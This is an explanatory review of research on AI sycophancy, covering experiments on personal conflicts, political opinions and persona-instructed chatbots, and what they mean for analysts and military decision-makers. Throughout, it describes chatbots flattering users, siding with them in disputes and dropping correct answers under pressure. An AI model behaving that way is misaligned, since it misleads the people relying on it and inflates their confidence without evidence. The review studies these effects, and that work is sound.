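# How AI advice that confirms a person's beliefs changes judgment and confidence, and what that means for analysts and military decision-makers

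## What belief-confirming advice is and how its effects are measured

Belief-confirming advice supports what a person already thinks, whether or not it is correct. People have always had it from friends, subordinates and paid advisers, and they now also get it from chatbots built on large language models. These models are programs that learn from huge amounts of text to answer questions in ordinary language. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) cites a figure of 900 million weekly users for ChatGPT alone by February 2026. Researchers have begun to measure how agreement from chatbots affects people's confidence, their willingness to reconsider, the quality of their decisions and their opinion of the adviser. Most participants in these studies are members of the public, and few studies directly test intelligence analysts or military staffs.

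Suppose an analyst is watching a neighbouring army move two brigades towards the border. She asks a chatbot whether the movements are part of an exercise and adds that she thinks they are. The chatbot replies that she is right.

The chatbot may have agreed with her because the evidence supports her view. For example, the brigades may make this trip every autumn and have left their bridging equipment at home. Or the chatbot may have made the same mistake she did. If the same press commentary shaped both her view and the model's training text, the model would have called the movements an exercise even if she had not given her opinion. Or it may have agreed because she gave her opinion, and would have found reasons to expect an attack if she had leaned towards that view. Only the third case is sycophancy, but the reply can look the same and make her more confident in all three.

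How much surer she ought to be depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable a piece of evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. The evidence here is the chatbot's "yes". Say she starts at 70% for an exercise, which is odds of 7 to 3, and take some invented figures for the chatbot:

- A model that weighs the evidence independently answers "exercise" 80% of the time when there is one and 20% of the time when there isn't. The ratio is 4, the odds become 28 to 3, and she should move to about 90%.
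- A model that has absorbed the same commentary as she has answers "exercise" 90% of the time when there is one and 70% of the time when there isn't. The ratio is about 1.3, and she should move to 75%.
- A model that agrees with whatever she proposes is equally likely to answer "yes" either way. The ratio is 1, and she should stay at 70%.

(These ratios cover the bare verdict only. A sycophantic reply may still mention a fact she had missed, and that fact deserves its own weight.)

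Belief-confirming advice can mislead people who are neither gullible nor biased. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) consider a perfectly rational reasoner who takes a chatbot's examples for an independent sample of the world, when the chatbot picked them to fit the reasoner's own hypothesis. Each example makes the reasoner more confident in that hypothesis but no closer to the truth.

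### Telling sycophancy from other agreement

Researchers can measure the effect of a user's opinion by asking an assistant the same question with and without it. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) did this with five assistants of the time in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. When the user suggested a wrong answer, even while saying they were really not sure, accuracy fell by up to 27%. In another test, the researchers first confirmed that every assistant could name who wrote each of 15 famous poems. They then asked for an analysis of each poem under the wrong poet's name, and the assistants often went along with the error. The preliminary check makes this result convincing because it rules out mistakes the assistants would have made anyway.

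Those models are long out of date, but researchers have since traced the effect of a stated opinion inside language models too. Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, found that the opinion enters the model's processing early and biases the answer the model then retrieves. Bare pushback, such as "Are you sure?", works through different components, which suppress the model's original correct answer.

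Researchers define sycophancy differently. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, count only the endorsement of a false belief that the user has signalled, and exclude errors that a model makes without such a signal. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, count agreement as sycophantic when the situation called for correction, qualification or resistance. Their grading system therefore labels the user's claim (valid, unsupported, contested and so on) before assessing the model's response, which avoids treating all agreement as sycophantic.

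Both definitions miss one case. If the analyst happens to be right, a model that agrees only because she stated her view has made no error, but its agreement still shouldn't change her 70% estimate. She can't know that she is right when she asks, so the useful definition for her is a causal one. Sycophancy is an AI system's tendency to agree with or flatter a user because of what the user thinks or wants, not because the evidence supports it.

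Many of the questions people bring to chatbots have no factual answer to check against. For these, *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses the term social sycophancy for affirming the user's actions, perspective or self-image. A chatbot can do this even while disagreeing with the user. If a user writes "I think I did something wrong" and the chatbot replies "You did what's right for you", it affirms the user's self-image by rejecting their literal claim.

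When there is no answer key, researchers have to judge the chatbot's behaviour itself. Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues (2026), in *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, built an eight-item questionnaire from the ratings of 877 people who read conversations between a user and a chatbot. Its three groups of items measure uncritical agreement, obsequiousness (flattery and eagerness to please) and excitement. Raters tended to like excitement and dislike obsequiousness, so a chatbot can score high on the scale without putting people off.

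### Why models agree

Developers tune chatbots partly on human ratings, through a procedure called reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of responses, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict which response they will prefer, and the developer adjusts the chatbot to produce responses that score well. Sharma and colleagues analysed 15,000 such comparisons and found that matching the user's views was one of the better predictors of which response people preferred, though truthfulness also counted in a response's favour. Shapira and colleagues show that training can magnify such a preference. If agreeing responses earn a higher average reward than correcting ones, even light training on that reward makes agreement with false beliefs more common. Something like this seems to have happened in April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with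 sycophancy* (2025), the company added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks as a reward signal, among other changes, and had to withdraw the resulting version of ChatGPT within days because it had become noticeably sycophantic. Human ratings are probably not the only cause. In three rating datasets, Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that the preferred response was more often the more agreeable of the pair than the less agreeable, but only by 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points, and the margin was often widest where the user's claim deserved agreement. They also found that placing a matching personal profile of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 points across 14 models.

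### Confirmation bias, automation bias and groupthink

Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek, interpret or weigh evidence in ways that favour what one already believes. It can arise without vanity. Batista and Griffiths review research on "positive testing", in which people look for cases they would expect to find if their idea were true. For example, someone worried about coffee might search for "caffeine health risks" instead of the more neutral "caffeine health effects". Positive testing is often a sensible way to search, and it misleads mainly when the source returns only confirming cases, as an agreeable chatbot does. Confirmation bias in the person and sycophancy in the chatbot can each occur without the other.

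Automation bias means relying on a machine's output more than its reliability warrants. For example, an operator might accept a faulty alert without checking the raw data, or miss a real problem because no alert sounded. In both cases the judgment comes from the machine. A sycophantic chatbot instead repeats the user's own judgment, and the user relies on it too much by treating that repetition as a second opinion.

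Groupthink is the tendency of a cohesive group to move towards agreement instead of testing alternatives. Members keep their doubts to themselves or take others' silence as agreement. Because groupthink occurs in groups, an experiment in which each person uses a chatbot alone does not measure it, even if every participant becomes more confident.

### Four outcomes

Confidence is how sure a person says they are that a judgment is right. Batista and Griffiths had participants rate it from 0 (certainly incorrect) to 100 (certainly correct). Conlon and Schwardmann asked people how certain they were that their best decision lay within a narrow band around the one they had made. Cheng and colleagues asked people to rate, on a seven-point scale, how far they were "in the right" in a quarrel. This last rating measures conviction and cannot be converted into a probability.

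Reconsideration is a person's readiness to lower their confidence, change a judgment or act as if they might be wrong. Cheng and colleagues measured it by asking participants how willing they were to apologise, try to improve the situation or change their own behaviour. They also looked for apologies in messages that participants wrote to the other party. Reconsideration needs to be measured separately from confidence because the analyst could, for example, ask for another satellite pass while still 90% sure of her judgment.

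Researchers can easily score accuracy when a task has a right answer, but otherwise they can only track what people choose. Conlon and Schwardmann recorded which way each participant was leaning before any advice (the initial leaning). In a task about sharing money, for instance, participants first indicated whether they were leaning towards sending either little or nothing, or a substantial amount. The final choice then shows whether they moved further in that direction or back from it, though neither movement is in itself an error.

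Measures of liking and trust cover how people rate the adviser and whether they would return to it. Cheng and colleagues asked about the quality of the response, trust in the AI's capability and integrity, and future use. Conlon and Schwardmann also let participants choose whether to use the same chatbot in a later conversation, and implemented the choice for a random 1% of them, which gave participants some reason to answer carefully.

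Calibration is how closely confidence matches accuracy. Judgments made with 80% confidence, for example, should be right 80% of the time. Suppose the analyst makes twenty judgments, each with 70% confidence, and gets fourteen right, so her confidence matches her accuracy exactly. She then starts discussing her judgments with a chatbot that tends to agree with her, makes the next twenty with 85% confidence, and again gets fourteen right. Her accuracy is still 70%, so she is now overconfident by 15 percentage points.

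Calibration can suffer even when the chatbot helps. Suppose its facts raise her score to fifteen right out of twenty, while its encouragement raises her confidence to 90%. She is now more accurate but worse calibrated. Forecasters often combine accuracy and calibration in a Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and what happened (1 if the call was right, 0 if it was wrong), where lower is better. Her score was 0.21 before she used the chatbot and is still 0.21, because her overconfidence cancelled out the gain in accuracy. A researcher who recorded only her confidence could not tell whether her accuracy had improved enough to justify it, and a commander who hears 90% may release a reserve that he would have held back at 70%.

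### Agreement compared with what?

Each of these outcomes needs a comparison group, and the choice of group changes what the study measures. Cheng and colleagues compared an AI that endorsed people's actions with one that disapproved of them. This design measures the difference between the two groups, but not how much each kind of response changed people's ratings. If people would rate themselves 4.0 on the seven-point scale without any AI response, 4.2 after endorsement and 3.2 after disapproval, the gap is one point, and disapproval accounts for 0.8 of it. (These figures are also invented.) Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral condition, and explain that readers often took supposedly neutral responses as implicit approval.

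A baseline model is a chatbot with no instruction to be more or less agreeable than usual. Researchers compare it with a more sycophantic version to measure the effect of extra agreeableness, which a developer or procurement office would want to know when choosing between settings. But ordinary chatbots already affirm users' actions more often than other people do, so a small difference may only mean that the baseline's agreeableness was already having most of the effect.

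Whether people should consult a chatbot at all is a separate question, and answering it requires a no-chat control group, whose members decide without discussing the matter with an AI. Conlon and Schwardmann included one alongside a baseline model and a more sycophantic model. Comparing people who chatted with those who did not measures the combined effect of everything in the conversation, including facts, counterarguments and time to think as well as agreement. A chatbot could therefore flatter its users and still leave them better off than if they had not used it.

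The measured effect of an affirming AI can depend on what it is compared with. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) assigned 1,364 people to an affirming AI, a challenging AI, a neutral AI or no AI for three weeks of conversations about personal matters. The neutral AI was instructed to stay impartial and lay out several perspectives, so it was not a baseline model. People who talked to the affirming AI felt more certain of their views than those who talked to the challenging one, but not significantly more certain than those who talked to the neutral one. From the first comparison alone, the researchers could have concluded that affirmation increases certainty. The wording of the question also matters. In a separate study of single conversations, people rated the affirming AI 0.39 standard deviations above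 the neutral one for providing certainty, but they were rating the AI's support, not the strength of their own belief.

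## Advice on personal conflicts

The experiments that Cheng and colleagues published in *Science* in March 2026 concern quarrels between relatives, friends and partners, which are very different from intelligence work. The results matter beyond that setting mainly because neither a flat, machine-like tone nor the knowledge that an AI had written the reply gave people any detectable protection from the influence of an agreeable reply.

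### How often the models took the user's side

Before testing people, the researchers tested 11 language models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. On average, the models affirmed users' actions 49 percentage points more often than humans did. On 3,027 requests for everyday advice, for instance, humans took the user's side 39% of the time and the models about 87%, a gap that Cheng and colleagues report as 48%. These rates leave out replies that took no explicit side, and the typical model took one in only 885 of its replies to those requests, or about three in ten.

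The researchers also used 2,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and other members vote on whether they were in the wrong. They chose only posts where the vote went against the poster, and the models sided with the poster in 51% of them. One poster had left bags of rubbish hanging from a tree because the park had no bins. A commenter replied that the missing bins meant visitors should take their rubbish home, while GPT-4o called the poster's intention to clean up "commendable". A third set contained 6,560 statements about potentially harmful acts, such as faking a supervisor's signature, and the models affirmed the act 47% of the time.

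In *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, a letter to *Science*, Meng (2026) accepts that the experiments establish a causal link between agreeable AI and people's behaviour, but questions the method. In a passage that Simanaitis (2026) quotes in *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy*, Meng objects that popular online comments and expert answers may not represent how people treat each other in real life, where they are likely to flatter too. In their reply, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI—Response* (2026), Cheng and colleagues agree that any single human baseline is imperfect, because people use the same chatbot as adviser, editor, assistant and neutral outsider. They chose human judges with no stake in the quarrel because people often see AI as that kind of outsider, and a second comparison with paid online raters gave similar results. They leave open whether a user's friends would side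 with the user more or less often than strangers do.

Meng's objection narrows what the 49% figure shows. A chatbot used in place of an outside reviewer agrees far more than outside reviewers do, but it may not agree more than a loyal friend would. The objection does not apply to the experiments on people, which compared one AI reply with another. The prevalence figures are also becoming outdated, since the models date from 2025 or earlier.

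### Two sets of vignettes and a live chat

Study 2a used four disputes from the same forum in which commenters had judged the poster to be in the wrong but GPT-4o had taken the poster's side. One poster had told his parents at a family Christmas that his wife was pregnant, three weeks after his sister-in-law's miscarriage. The sister-in-law found out and spent the rest of the day in tears.

Each of the 804 participants imagined being the poster in one of these disputes and read an AI's reply. Some read that they were not in the wrong, while others read that they were, and why. The researchers also made some replies sound like a close friend and others flat and impersonal. Participants then wrote a message to the other person in the dispute, and afterwards rated how much they were in the right and how willing they were to make amends.

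Study 2b, with 801 people, used only the impersonal replies. An AI wrote all of them, but this time the researchers told some participants that the writer was another person and told others that it was an AI.

In study 3, 800 people each discussed a real quarrel of their own in an eight-turn live chat with one of two versions of GPT-4o. To take part, they had to remember a quarrel very similar to an example the researchers gave, such as leaving a sibling out of a party. The researchers instructed one version of the model to treat the user's actions as reasonable, justified and morally acceptable, and the other to treat them as unreasonable, unjustified and morally unacceptable. Both had to stay polite and empathic. The affirming version endorsed users about as often as leading commercial chatbots do.

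In all three experiments, people who received affirming replies felt more in the right and less willing to make amends than people who received disapproving ones. The table gives the differences in scale points, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. The trust scales run from 0 to 7 and the others from 1 to 7.

| Affirming minus disapproving AI | Vignettes, tone varied (2a) | Vignettes, stated source varied (2b) | Live chat (3) |
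|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling "in the right" | +2.07 (1.75 to 2.39) | +1.55 (1.21 to 1.88) | +1.03 (0.81 to 1.26) |
| Willingness to make amends | −1.34 (−1.65 to −1.03) | −1.04 (−1.36 to −0.71) | −0.49 (−0.75 to −0.22) |
| Quality of the response | +0.64 (0.30 to 0.97) | +0.90 (0.56 to 1.25) | +0.46 (0.27 to 0.66) |
| Trust in the adviser's capability | +0.47 (0.14 to 0.79) | +0.68 (0.33 to 1.02) | +0.43 (0.23 to 0.62) |
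| Trust in the adviser's integrity | +0.61 (0.23 to 0.98) | +0.68 (0.26 to 1.09) | +0.45 (0.22 to 0.68) |
| Intention to return | +0.83 (0.42 to 1.23) | +0.96 (0.55 to 1.38) | +0.61 (0.33 to 0.88) |

Cheng and colleagues also express the first two rows as percentages of the disapproving group's average. Across the three experiments, feeling in the right was about 62%, 43% and 25% higher, and willingness to make amends was about 28%, 21% and 10% lower. The differences in scale points are safer to use, because the percentages depend on how the answers are numbered. If the researchers had numbered the seven answers from 0 to 6 instead of 1 to 7, the same responses would have produced an increase of about 33% rather than 25%.

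The messages to the other person are a partial check on the ratings, because people wrote them in their own words. In an exploratory analysis, 75% of the writers who had received disapproving replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received affirming ones. The difference is large, but it comes from messages written during an experiment. In the vignettes the other person was imaginary, and the live-chat ratings recorded people's intentions straight after the conversation, not what they later did.

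Another exploratory analysis found that the affirming replies were less likely to mention the other person or consider that person's perspective. People may therefore have become surer of themselves partly because they had less of the other side to think about, and not only because the AI agreed with them. Testing replies that agreed with the user but also set out the other person's view would separate these two explanations, but none of the three experiments did this.

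These effects all followed a single reply or one short chat. In Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships*, Dana Calacci, who studies the social impact of AI at Pennsylvania State University, says that sycophancy tends to get worse the longer a person interacts with a model. If so, chatbots may be more agreeable in regular use than in a brief chat. The effect on the user may not grow at the same rate, though, because people might get used to the praise and discount it.

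### What failed to protect people

In study 2a, a friendly style somewhat changed how much people trusted the AI's integrity. But tone didn't significantly change people's ratings of themselves, including how far they felt in the right, or the effect of affirmation on those ratings. An organisation that removes a chatbot's chatty phrasing therefore shouldn't assume it has also removed the influence of the chatbot's agreement.

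Study 2a separated agreement from chattiness but not from compliments. The flat replies left out the greetings and reassurance but kept some of the praise. In the pregnancy case, for example, the flat affirming reply still called the man thoughtful. A non-significant interaction is also weak evidence that two effects are equal, because detecting a change in an effect takes many more people than detecting the effect itself.

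Study 2b showed a similar pattern for the believed source of the reply. When participants believed that a person had written it, they rated its quality 0.64 points higher and trusted the writer's integrity 1.09 points more than when they believed an AI had written it. They were also more willing to return to that adviser. Yet participants still took on the affirming reply's view of the quarrel when they believed it came from an AI, and its effect on their sense of being right and their willingness to make amends did not differ significantly between the two sources.

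Several of the same researchers later tried more explicit warnings in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026). In this study, 2,610 people talked about a real conflict to an affirming chatbot built on the same instructions as the one in study 3. Some saw no label, while others saw one of three banners throughout the chat. The first banner identified the chatbot as an AI, the second warned that it might agree with them even when they were wrong, and the third added to that warning a statement about harm to relationships and well-being.

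Identifying the chatbot as an AI had no detectable effect on anything the researchers measured. The two explicit warnings lowered trust and perceived objectivity by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations, but did not significantly change how strongly people felt they were in the right or how willing they were to make amends. A small benefit remains possible, because the confidence intervals for the two warnings include reductions in feeling in the right of up to 0.19 or 0.20 standard deviations, which is above the 0.15 that the researchers had set as the smallest effect of interest. Even that would be modest next to the gap between the two chatbots in study 3, which works out at roughly 0.6 standard deviations if the groups were of equal size.

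Perceived objectivity was the only factor in study 2b associated with a stronger effect. The more objective participants thought the adviser was, the more an affirming reply raised their sense of being right (an interaction of 0.72) and lowered their willingness to make amends (an interaction of −0.52). People who consult a chatbot because it has no stake in the office's arguments could therefore be especially influenced by its agreement. An analyst might discount a colleague's agreement as politeness but accept the same words from a chatbot as an outside check.

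That reading assumes that perceived objectivity causes the stronger effect, which study 2b did not establish. The researchers measured how objective the adviser seemed but did not experimentally vary it. People may well call an adviser objective because its reply has already convinced them. In the warning-label experiment, random assignment did lower perceived objectivity, but only by 0.11 standard deviations, which is too little to settle whether it causes the effect. Still, it seems clear that people can't easily spot an adviser that has taken their side. In their written reflections, participants described the AI as objective or unbiased about as often after affirming replies (7%) as after disapproving ones (8%).

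Cheng and colleagues found much the same effects after accounting for demographics, personality and attitudes to AI, although in study 2a people's sense of being right rose somewhat more if they viewed AI more favourably. They conclude that almost anyone can be susceptible. Their participants were English-speaking members of the US public with an average age of 38. The experiments did not examine whether professional training in weighing evidence makes a difference, so the conclusion doesn't extend to people with that training.

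### How much of the gap came from disapproval

The experiments had no neutral reply and no group that went without a chat, so the differences in the table may be due as much to the AI's disapproval as to its affirmation. When Cheng and colleagues write that sycophantic AI "reduced" people's willingness to repair a conflict, they are comparing those people with others who had just been told by another AI that they were in the wrong.

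The published differences and percentages imply each group's average rating. On the seven-point scale, people rated themselves at about 5.3, 5.1 and 5.2 in the three experiments after affirming replies, and at about 3.3, 3.6 and 4.2 after disapproving ones. The effect was smaller in the live chat, the third experiment, almost entirely because ratings after disapproving replies were higher. People may have resisted an AI that blamed them for their own quarrel, or they may have begun the chat surer of themselves than people who were only imagining a dispute.

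Willingness to make amends shows the reverse pattern, averaging around 5 after disapproval in every experiment and about 3.7, 3.9 and 4.4 after affirmation. The quarrels and participants differed between experiments, so neither set of averages shows how people would have answered without advice. Still, the averages make it unlikely that the two causes contribute in the same proportions to both outcomes.

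A neutral condition is possible but hard to build, because readers may take neutrality for approval. In their experiments on personal conversations, Ibrahim and colleagues countered the models' bias towards agreement by running each neutral reply through the model a second time to remove any remaining validation. Affirmation did not leave people significantly more certain than this neutral AI did. This result fits the idea that criticism accounts for a good part of the gap in study 3, but the comparison is only suggestive because the two studies differed in length and in the question asked.

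Cheng and colleagues suggest that uncritical affirmation may leave people worse off than if they had never asked for advice. That may be true, but their study couldn't test it because it lacked a no-chat group like the one in Conlon and Schwardmann's study.

Participants in the experiments also rated how far they were in the right only after reading the reply or finishing the chat, not before. It is therefore uncertain whether the affirming reply in the vignettes confirmed what they already believed. If a participant thought the man with the pregnancy news had been thoughtless, a reply saying he had done nothing wrong contradicted their view. Part of the effect in studies 2a and 2b may therefore be ordinary persuasion. Study 3 is closer to belief-confirming advice because participants described their own side of a real quarrel, although some may have felt guilty before the chat.

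The vignettes are better evidence than study 3 on whether affirmation made people's judgments worse. Forum members had judged each poster to be in the wrong, so a reader who came away feeling more in the right had moved further from that consensus. The real quarrels in study 3 had no outside judgment to compare against, and the researchers had deliberately asked about ambiguous situations in which either party might have a reasonable case. Some participants who lost their willingness to apologise may have owed no apology, and the disapproving chatbot may have persuaded some blameless people to offer one. Study 3 is strong evidence that the chatbot's stance changes what people think of their own conduct, but not that the people it affirmed were mistaken.

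The higher trust in affirming replies also needs careful interpretation, because the alternative was an adviser that condemned what the user had done. Yu and Rau (2026), in *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework*, tested a wider range of responses. About 1,000 people read accounts of conflicts at work or in private life, each followed by an AI response at one of five levels: critical, neutral, mildly affirmative, sycophantic or effusively flattering. Trust and perceived competence rose as responses became less critical, then fell as they became more fawning. An experiment with only two of these levels could therefore find that agreement raises or lowers trust, depending on which two it compared.

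Meng worries that a less sycophantic AI might seem less empathetic and less useful, and so lose users. If the inverted U holds outside the questionnaire, developers could remove much of the flattery before trust fell. But Yu and Rau's participants judged replies to other people's conflicts, and people may notice a chatbot's flattery more easily when it is aimed at someone else.

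## Conversations about political and policy opinions

In the conflict experiments by Cheng and colleagues, every participant heard either approval or disapproval, so nobody could tell how much of the gap came from each. Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) included a group that heard neither in their study of political opinions, *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*. A chatbot that validated people's views made those views more extreme and more certain, and one that challenged them had the opposite effect. In a similar study, *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) found that people grew more confident on average, but the rise did not differ significantly between an accuracy-first AI and a flattering one. Their experiment was much smaller, though, and would probably have missed an effect of the size that Rathje and colleagues found.

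### Validation, challenge and a chat about pets

*Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (Hedrih, 2026) describes three experiments that Rathje and colleagues ran with a total of 3,285 people, including roughly equal numbers of Democratic and Republican supporters. In the first experiment, 1,083 Americans had a short conversation with GPT-4o. Some discussed gun control with a baseline model, some with a version told to validate and affirm their perspective, and some with a version told to question their beliefs and offer other perspectives. A fourth group talked to the chatbot about owning dogs and cats. Before and after the conversation, participants rated how far they agreed with gun control and how certain they were.

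The pet group serves as a control. Its members answered the same questions twice and used a chatbot in between, but they did not discuss gun control with it, so neither repeating the questions nor using a chatbot can explain why the other groups ended up with different opinions.

The researchers then repeated the design with 1,019 people, the newer GPT-5 and three other topics: abortion, immigration and universal healthcare.

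Attitude extremity is how far a person's answer lies from the neutral middle of the scale. *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* (Iyer, 2025) quotes the preprint's effect sizes. The validating chatbot raised extremity by 2.68 percentage points and certainty by 4.04. The challenging chatbot lowered extremity by 2.28 points compared with the pet chat, and also lowered certainty.

These shifts are small. On a scale from 0 to 100, a shift of 2.68 points would move someone from 80 to just under 83. But a large shift would have been surprising after one brief conversation on subjects where many people made up their minds long ago. The before-and-after ratings can't show whether the change lasted or whether more conversations would have added to it.

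If both extremity figures use the pet chat as the comparison, people who talked to the validating and challenging chatbots ended up about five points apart in extremity, and the challenging chatbot accounts for nearly half of that gap. Its share may be different for personal quarrels.

The baseline model did not significantly raise extremity, although the researchers had predicted that it would. Iyer takes this to mean that ordinary GPT-4o did not behave like a sycophantic chatbot in this setting. That is plausible, but the study could have missed a smaller effect. The baseline group is the most relevant one for someone who opens a chatbot and starts arguing about gun control, and its results give no clear sign that the conversation would entrench their views.

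Participants who talked with the validating chatbots also became more inclined to see themselves as better than average on traits such as intelligence and empathy. This is stronger evidence of overconfidence than the certainty ratings are. Political attitudes can't be checked against a correct answer, and a person who becomes surer about gun control may have heard a good argument for it. A short political chat is much less likely to contain good evidence about how empathetic someone is. People also already tend to place themselves above average, and since no more than half of any group can be above its median, raising their ratings further makes them less accurate as a group.

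The challenging chatbot made people less extreme and less certain, but they enjoyed the validating one more and chose it over the challenging one. They also saw the validating chatbot as unbiased and the challenging one as highly biased. They were right about the challenging chatbot, which was instructed to question whatever they believed, but wrong about the validating one, whose instructions were just as partial. This fits the conflict experiments, in which people described an adviser as objective about as often when it took their side as when it didn't.

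The effect sizes are provisional. Hedrih noted in January 2026 that the work was a preprint that had not been peer reviewed, and Naveed and Fain still cited its first version later that year. It does not seem to have been published in a journal.

### One-sided facts and validation

A validating chatbot usually tells people that their view is reasonable and also gives them supporting facts. Rathje and colleagues separated the two in their third experiment, with 1,183 people and three models (GPT-5, Claude and Gemini). They dropped the baseline model and made two versions each of the validating and challenging chatbots. One version gave facts about the topic, while the other only validated or disagreed.

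When the chatbots gave facts, people's attitudes were more extreme after validation than after challenge. Iyer reports no such difference when the chatbots gave no facts. Rathje and colleagues conclude that the one-sided presentation of facts caused the effects on extremity and certainty, while validation increased enjoyment.

On this account, a developer who removes the compliments may make a chatbot less pleasant without making it less influential. The result also bears on whether affirming replies in the conflict experiments worked partly by leaving out the other side, which those experiments left open. In the political conversations, what the replies included seems to have mattered more than the praise.

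True facts can mislead when they all support one side. Suppose, using invented numbers, that someone is 70% sure a four-day week would not reduce a company's output. A chatbot can draw on three facts that support this belief and three that count against it, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.5 in its own direction. If it presents all six, they cancel out and the person should stay at 70%. If it presents only the three supporting facts, and the person takes them for a fair sample of the evidence, their odds rise from 7 to 3 to almost 8 to 1, or about 89%. The person has weighed each fact correctly but, like Batista and Griffiths's rational reasoner, has not accounted for how the facts were selected.

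The experiment leaves some doubt about how much of the effect comes from confirming facts. Iyer describes a comparison between validating and challenging chatbots, so facts could have widened the gap by making the validating chatbot more convincing, the challenging one more convincing, or both. A chatbot that disagrees without giving reasons is also easy to ignore. And finding a significant difference with facts but not without them does not establish that facts made the difference larger, which would require testing the two differences directly against each other.

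The experiment also did not test a chatbot that validated the user while presenting facts from both sides. If facts alone explain the increase in certainty, such a chatbot should leave people no more certain than a neutral one would.

### Four personas of one model

Naveed and Fain approached the subject from the other end. They first measured how sycophantic an AI was on standard tests and then asked whether the people who talked to it reacted accordingly. They used one model, GPT-5.4-mini, and gave it four "personas", three of them through written instructions:

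- The accuracy-first persona, which they call "objective", had to judge claims on their merits, correct mistakes directly and keep its position unless the user offered new evidence or a good reason. It also had to stay respectful.
- The baseline had no persona instructions.
- The mildly sycophantic persona opened with agreement and raised any concerns gently.
- The strongly sycophantic persona had orders never to say that the user was wrong, and to back down if the user objected.

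The tests confirmed that the instructions worked. In one, a user repeatedly argued for a wrong answer to a factual question. By the end, the accuracy-first persona was right 81.9% of the time, the baseline 59.6% and the strongly sycophantic persona 8.7%. All four personas scored between 53% and 55% on a general knowledge test without that pressure, so the instructions had affected how readily the model yielded to pressure, not its general knowledge. In another test, the researchers presented 1,591 conflicts twice, once from each party's point of view. The strongly sycophantic persona cleared both parties in 63% of the conflicts, which is probably more than the share in which neither was at fault. The baseline cleared both in 25% and the accuracy-first persona in 19%.

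In the opinion study, 200 people in the United States each discussed three proposals with the same persona: stronger content moderation by social media companies, a four-day workweek as the standard, and government bans on single-use plastics. Participants rated their agreement and their confidence on five-point scales before and after each discussion. The discussions averaged only 3.4 exchanges.

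The table compares the personas' behaviour in the tests with what happened to the people who talked to them. An opinion counts as "strengthened" if it moved away from the neutral midpoint.

| Share, in % | Accuracy-first | Baseline | Mildly sycophantic | Strongly sycophantic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct after pressure from a user | 81.9 | 59.6 | 44.7 | 8.7 |
| Accepted the user's framing | 20.3 | 50.5 | 58.8 | 71.6 |
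| Discussions in which the opinion changed | 36.1 | 37.7 | 35.7 | 38.9 |
| Discussions in which the opinion strengthened | 19.0 | 28.3 | 28.0 | 26.4 |
| Discussions in which confidence fell | 13.9 | 3.6 | 7.0 | 9.7 |

The personas differed greatly in the tests but much less in their effects on people. Confidence rose by 0.38 points on average, and the rise did not differ significantly between personas (p = 0.298, meaning chance alone would produce differences at least this large about 30% of the time). How often people changed their opinions also did not differ significantly between personas.

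They did differ in the direction of the changes. Compared with the baseline, the accuracy-first persona moved people 0.36 points further towards disagreeing with the proposal under discussion. Naveed and Fain warn that people didn't necessarily move away from their original view or towards a correct one. All three proposals call for a change, and an AI that looks for weak points in an argument may have found more of them in the case for change because that was the case it was given.

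Confidence fell in 13.9% of discussions with the accuracy-first persona, against 3.6% with the baseline. After adjusting for the topic and people's starting views, Naveed and Fain estimate that the odds of a fall were about five times as high with the accuracy-first persona (95% confidence interval about 2 to about 14). The interval is wide because confidence rarely fell, in about 20 of roughly 150 discussions with the accuracy-first persona and about 5 of roughly 150 with the baseline. An overall test across the four personas was just short of statistical significance after the researchers corrected for the number of outcomes they tested (p = 0.056).

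The pattern across personas is another reason for caution. The share of people whose confidence fell was more than twice as high with the strongly sycophantic persona as with the baseline. If an AI's agreement protects people's confidence, that share should have been the lowest of the four. Perhaps some people grew suspicious of an AI that accepted everything they said, or the baseline's figure was low by chance. The accuracy-first persona still had the highest share, but comparing it with the baseline probably makes its effect look larger than it is.

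### How people rated the accuracy-first persona

Participants liked the accuracy-first persona least. On a five-point scale, they rated it about 0.7 to 0.8 points lower than the other personas for treating their viewpoint respectfully, and about 0.5 to 0.6 points lower for satisfaction. They also trusted its information and reasoning about 0.5 points less than the baseline's. Its average ratings were still favourable, at 3.66 for respect, 3.76 for satisfaction and 3.73 for trust. The baseline and the two sycophantic personas did not differ significantly on any of these measures, so there was no sign that people preferred an already agreeable model when it was made more flattering.

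This doesn't show that people prefer wrong answers, because the accuracy figures come from factual questions that the participants never saw. The participants discussed policy proposals, which have no correct answer. The personas also differed in manner. The accuracy-first persona was told to skip unnecessary praise, push back directly and stop once it had made its point, while the sycophantic personas were told to be warm. Naveed and Fain acknowledge that they cannot tell whether people minded the disagreement or the way the AI expressed it. If manner was the problem, a developer could fix it without making the AI less accurate.

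In a separate study, 198 other people drafted two emails and revised them with feedback from one of the personas. A language model graded the revised emails about 0.3 points higher than the drafts on a scale from 0 to 5. Final quality did not differ significantly between personas, although people who used the accuracy-first persona added about 15 words per email, compared with 7 to 9 for the others.

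### What 200 people could have shown

Each persona had about 50 participants, while the groups in the gun-control experiment had about 270 each if they were equal in size. Three discussions per person make up only part of the difference, because one person's three answers tend to be similar.

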